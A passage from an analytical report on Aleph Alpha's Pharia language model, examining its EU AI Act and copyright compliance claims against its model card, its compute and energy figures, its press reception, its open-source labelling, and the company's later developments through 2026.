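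Newer models of similar size far surpass Pharia. EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a European model from December 2024, scored 65.7% on the same instruction-following test and 56.4% on MMLU in German. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, released in July 2025, has little more than half of Pharia's parameters but can process about 256,000 tokens at once, compared with Pharia's 8,192. Dalerci and colleagues tested it and 38 other models, none of them from Aleph Alpha, for use in German public administration, the company's core market.

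## The EU AI Act claim and how the release was received

Pharia trailed Llama on most tests, so Aleph Alpha needed another reason for ministries and large companies to choose it. The company offered legal compliance, but worded the promise differently in different places.

### What the company promised

Aleph Alpha makes the strongest version of the claim in its press release, where it writes that it trained both models "in full compliance with applicable EU and national regulations", including copyright and data privacy law. The word "applicable" narrows the claim a great deal. The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Those duties began a year after the launch, so in August 2024 a company could comply fully with all applicable law without meeting any of them.

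In the model card, Aleph Alpha drops the word "full" and names the laws. It states that its text and data mining follows the EU's 2019 copyright directive and that it complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The data protection sentence mentions only the aligned model, which is probably a drafting slip, since both models come from the same pre-training.

Aleph Alpha is most careful in its claims about the AI Act. It says it took the Act into account "to the extent possible and foreseeable" and promises to adapt its products and the model card as the law develops. This commits the company to trying to comply without guaranteeing that it will, which was reasonable in August 2024 because the European Commission had not yet explained what much of the Act meant in practice.

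Coverage of the release left out some of this caution. McKay's *Aleph Alpha Releases Pharia* called the models "EU-Compliant" in its headline and said the company claimed full compliance with the anticipated requirements of the AI Act. Aleph Alpha had not claimed that, although its press release could easily have given readers the same impression.

Aleph Alpha also gives little evidence for the two claims it makes firmly, on the GDPR and copyright. The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and the company doesn't name one in the model card. In its list of risks, it says the models may seem to produce personal information, but that this doesn't necessarily mean the information was in the training data, because models also invent things. That is true, but some of the information could still have been there. The copyright claim may well be correct, but the company doesn't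 explain how it detected opt-outs, so publishers can't tell from the card whether it respected theirs.

### When the Act applies to Pharia

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as Cooley notes. Aleph Alpha has until 2 August 2027 to bring Pharia into compliance, because Article 111 of the Act sets that later deadline for models that were already on the market.

Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), but the new deadlines in the European Parliament's summary are for high-risk AI systems. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. These dates could matter to Aleph Alpha's customers. For example, an authority that used Pharia to screen job applicants would probably be running a high-risk system and would have its own duties.

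Pharia does not qualify for either of two exemptions in the Act. The first covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Aleph Alpha sells Pharia commercially. The second covers models under a free and open-source licence, which must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute them. The free download is limited to non-commercial purposes, a restriction that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list as disqualifying. Even a suitable licence would have lifted only the duties to document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it. The duties on copyright and on summarizing the training data, where the card is weakest, would still apply.

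### The card and the Act's requirements

Article 53 gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, specified in Annex XI, that authorities can request. They must give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information, specified in Annex XII. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify opt-outs, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

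Only the summary has to be public. A gap in the model card is therefore no breach in itself, and Aleph Alpha may have the missing facts in its files. But the card is all that most outsiders have, and the company cites its "transparent model cards" as evidence of its approach in Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance*, a later blog post. The table compares the card with the main items in Article 53 and the two annexes:

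| Information | In the model card |
|---|---|
| Tasks, acceptable uses, licence, distribution | Yes |
| Architecture and size | Yes: 27 layers, 7,041,544,704 parameters |
| Input and output format, maximum length | Yes: text, up to 8,192 tokens |
| How to build the model into other software | Mostly: sample code for two libraries, without version numbers or memory needs |
| Release date | No |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | Partly: the stages, with few reasons |
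| Type, origin, amount and filtering of data | Partly: much on filtering, no names of datasets |
| Checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Partly: exclusion of websites, no method for detecting bias |
| Computing resources and training time | Yes |
| Energy consumption | Partly: maximum power per processor |
| Copyright policy | No: only a statement of compliance |
| Public summary of training content | No: only a general description |

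The model card gives an engineer who wants to connect the model to other software most of what the annexes list, but it gives a newspaper publisher much less. Under the Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary, providers are asked to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they scraped most. The card's language breakdown and description of sources would be a start, but Aleph Alpha would have to add nearly all the dataset and domain names.

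The card's entry on training methods probably names the wrong method of preference training. If so, the error would matter little to an engineer, but a regulator relying on the card would have the wrong method on file.

The missing release date is trivial because anyone can find it in the file history, but the missing method for detecting bias matters more. Aleph Alpha illustrates systemic bias in the card with a model that invents a software engineer called John Doe. It leaves users to track such biases themselves, without any measurements to help them decide where to look.

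### Compute and energy

The card covers computing resources best. The OSAI Index rates its detail on hardware and resource use as above average, and the card gives enough information to check most of the figures.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Aleph Alpha gives one figure for each phase of pre-training:

$$2.75 \times 10^{23} + 1.68 \times 10^{23} = 4.43 \times 10^{23}$$

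The first phase ran on Nvidia's A100 processors for 356,000 processor-hours. At the measured average of 215 trillion operations per second, this comes to $2.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations, almost exactly the stated figure. The second phase ran on the newer H100 for 96,000 processor-hours at 520 trillion operations per second, which comes to $1.80 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about 7% more than stated. However, 350,000 training steps at 3.6 seconds each on 256 processors would have taken only about 90,000 processor-hours, which does match the stated compute. The other 6,000 processor-hours may have been spent on restarts or other interruptions.

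The same step times imply that training took about 58 days for the first phase and 15 for the second, if all 256 processors ran throughout.

The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text as a general-purpose model if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. This threshold is indicative, so a model above it could still fall outside the definition if it could do only one narrow task. Pharia has broad uses, and its training took more than four times the threshold. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each training token, gives a lower total of $3.25 \times 10^{23}$, which is still more than three times the threshold.

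The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Pharia used about a twenty-third of that. Providers of models above this threshold must also test them for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Aleph Alpha is very unlikely to face these duties, so the card's lack of tests for dangerous capabilities is not a gap under the Act.

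The compute figure also matters to customers, because Aleph Alpha expects them to train the models further. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Pharia, that would be about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 190,000 A100 hours. Ordinary training on a firm's own documents would use a tiny fraction of this.

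On energy, Aleph Alpha gives only the maximum power of each processor, 400 watts for the A100 and 700 for the H100. Multiplying by the hours gives an upper limit:

$$356{,}000 \times 0.4 + 96{,}000 \times 0.7 = 209{,}600 \text{ kWh}$$

This is about 210 megawatt-hours, as much as 60 households would use in a year at 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. The processors would have used less whenever they ran below full power, but the figure leaves out cooling, the rest of the servers, the trial models and all training after pre-training. Annex XI allows a provider that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from the computing resources, so Aleph Alpha could have added a usable estimate in one line.

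The company reports zero carbon emissions for the A100 processors because the data centre ran on hydropower. It gives no emissions figure for the H100s, which account for about a third of the energy in this calculation.

### Press and user reactions

Despite the article's headline, McKay was sceptical about compliance. Nobody outside the company had audited the models, and the training data was unavailable, so the claims rested entirely on Aleph Alpha's own oversight. McKay asked how regulators would verify them.

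Under the Act, the Commission can demand documentation and, if that is insufficient, evaluate a model itself. It has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, but the duties it would enforce apply to a model as old as Pharia only from 2027. These powers help regulators more than customers, who still have to trust the company's claims or negotiate for evidence in a contract.

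McKay also credited Aleph Alpha with publishing safety results that showed its aligned model doing worse than Llama. The credit is deserved, since the company could easily have left the comparison out.

Users in the German AI community had more practical complaints, which Durner (2024) collected in *Pharia-1-LLM* in the week after the launch: the models were hard to install, they relied on the company's own software, the licence ruled out commercial use, and the context window was short. Durner added that "experiences vary". This was a blogger's summary of online discussion, so it can't show how common the problems were.

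Aleph Alpha partly fixed the installation problem within a day by adding the Transformers copy of the control model. The context window was a more lasting limitation. It holds 8,192 tokens for the prompt and answer together, or about 4,000 German words at Pharia's average rate, while Llama 3.1 could handle about 128,000 tokens. This was a serious handicap for a company that sold its models for work on contracts and official files, because users would have to split a long contract into pieces.

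Durner's harshest comments were about openness. Aleph Alpha had not answered Durner's many questions, and Durner thought "shared source" described the release better than "open". Others had called the release a "marketing stunt", which Durner found plausible. That seems too harsh, since Aleph Alpha used more than 450,000 processor-hours, a lot for a stunt, and also offered the models to paying customers. But Durner's prediction that Pharia would not attract a lively community like Llama's was sensible, since few developers will build on a model they can't use commercially.

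### Open source or open weights?

In the press release, Aleph Alpha describes its models and training code as "open-source for non-commercial research and educational purposes". This contradicts the usual definition of open source, under which a licence may not exclude fields of use such as business. The company also wrongly calls itself the first industrial research institution in the world to open its training code, since Meta had published the code for its OPT models in 2022.

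Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index), placed Pharia "somewhere in the middle of the pack" and called it more an open-weights model than an open-source one. The index assesses 14 features, including data, weights, code, documentation and licence. In its August 2026 list, Pharia was still near the middle, ahead of Llama 3.1 but behind the European models EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra.

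If anything, the index's rating is slightly generous. It lists the base model's weights as released but links to the control model, which had already been instruction-tuned. The card lists no download for the base model, so a researcher studying the effects of instruction tuning would have nothing to compare the control model with.

Pharia's predecessor, Luminous, had done much better on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which listed it near the top until at least May 2024, according to Dingemanse. The European index's researchers found a good deal of documentation for Luminous but no model to download. The two results are compatible because Stanford's index scores what a developer discloses, even about a model it keeps to itself, whereas the European index also scores what other people can obtain and reuse. Aleph Alpha gave outsiders much more to work with when it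 released Pharia.

Dingemanse also speculated that Luminous might have been another provider's model under a new name, and that Pharia appeared to be the product of a partnership with the Finnish laboratory Silo AI. The suspicion about Luminous rests on the lack of demonstrations and documentation by 2025, when Aleph Alpha had already retired it. Aleph Alpha states in the model card that Pharia's training started from random parameters, and it names its own research company as the developer. The compute figures are also consistent with each other, which would be hard to explain if the company had merely relabelled someone else's model. A partner could still have helped with the work.

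### What happened next

In September 2024, weeks after the release, Aleph Alpha's founder Jonas Andrulis told Bloomberg that "just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model" (reported by Dingemanse). The remark confirmed the company's shift towards software and services, which had already shaped the launch.

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that Aleph Alpha would sign only the first two. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the company as a signatory without mentioning any limit, although it does note that xAI signed only one chapter. The difference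 has little practical effect, because the safety and security chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

The copyright chapter is more relevant to Pharia's weak points. Signatories agree to respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect web pages, and to name a contact for rights holders' complaints. In its blog post on the signing, Aleph Alpha says it helped shape the code and argued for strong copyright standards. It does not say whether it will apply those standards to the models it had already released.

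By April 2026, Reuters reporters Mukherjee and Pasquini were describing Aleph Alpha as having abandoned large language model development. That description proved premature when the company released Kolibri, a German and English model, on 3 October 2026. Kolibri has 78 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion for each token. Kumar (2026) reports in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* that the company trained it from scratch, with the AI Act in mind "from the ground up", and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Kolibri will be a better test of the company's legal claims than Pharia because it came out after August 2025. If it counts as a general-purpose model, as seems likely, the duties on copyright and training data applied from the day of its release.

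Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha in April 2026, and the two companies signed the definitive merger agreement on 16 September. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the combined company's reported value as 20 billion dollars. It would have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, and Heidelberg would become a research centre. When Cohere announced the signing, regulators still had to approve the deal, and it appears not to have closed by early December 2026. If it closes before August 2027, the Cohere group will be responsible for bringing Pharia's documentation into line with the Act.
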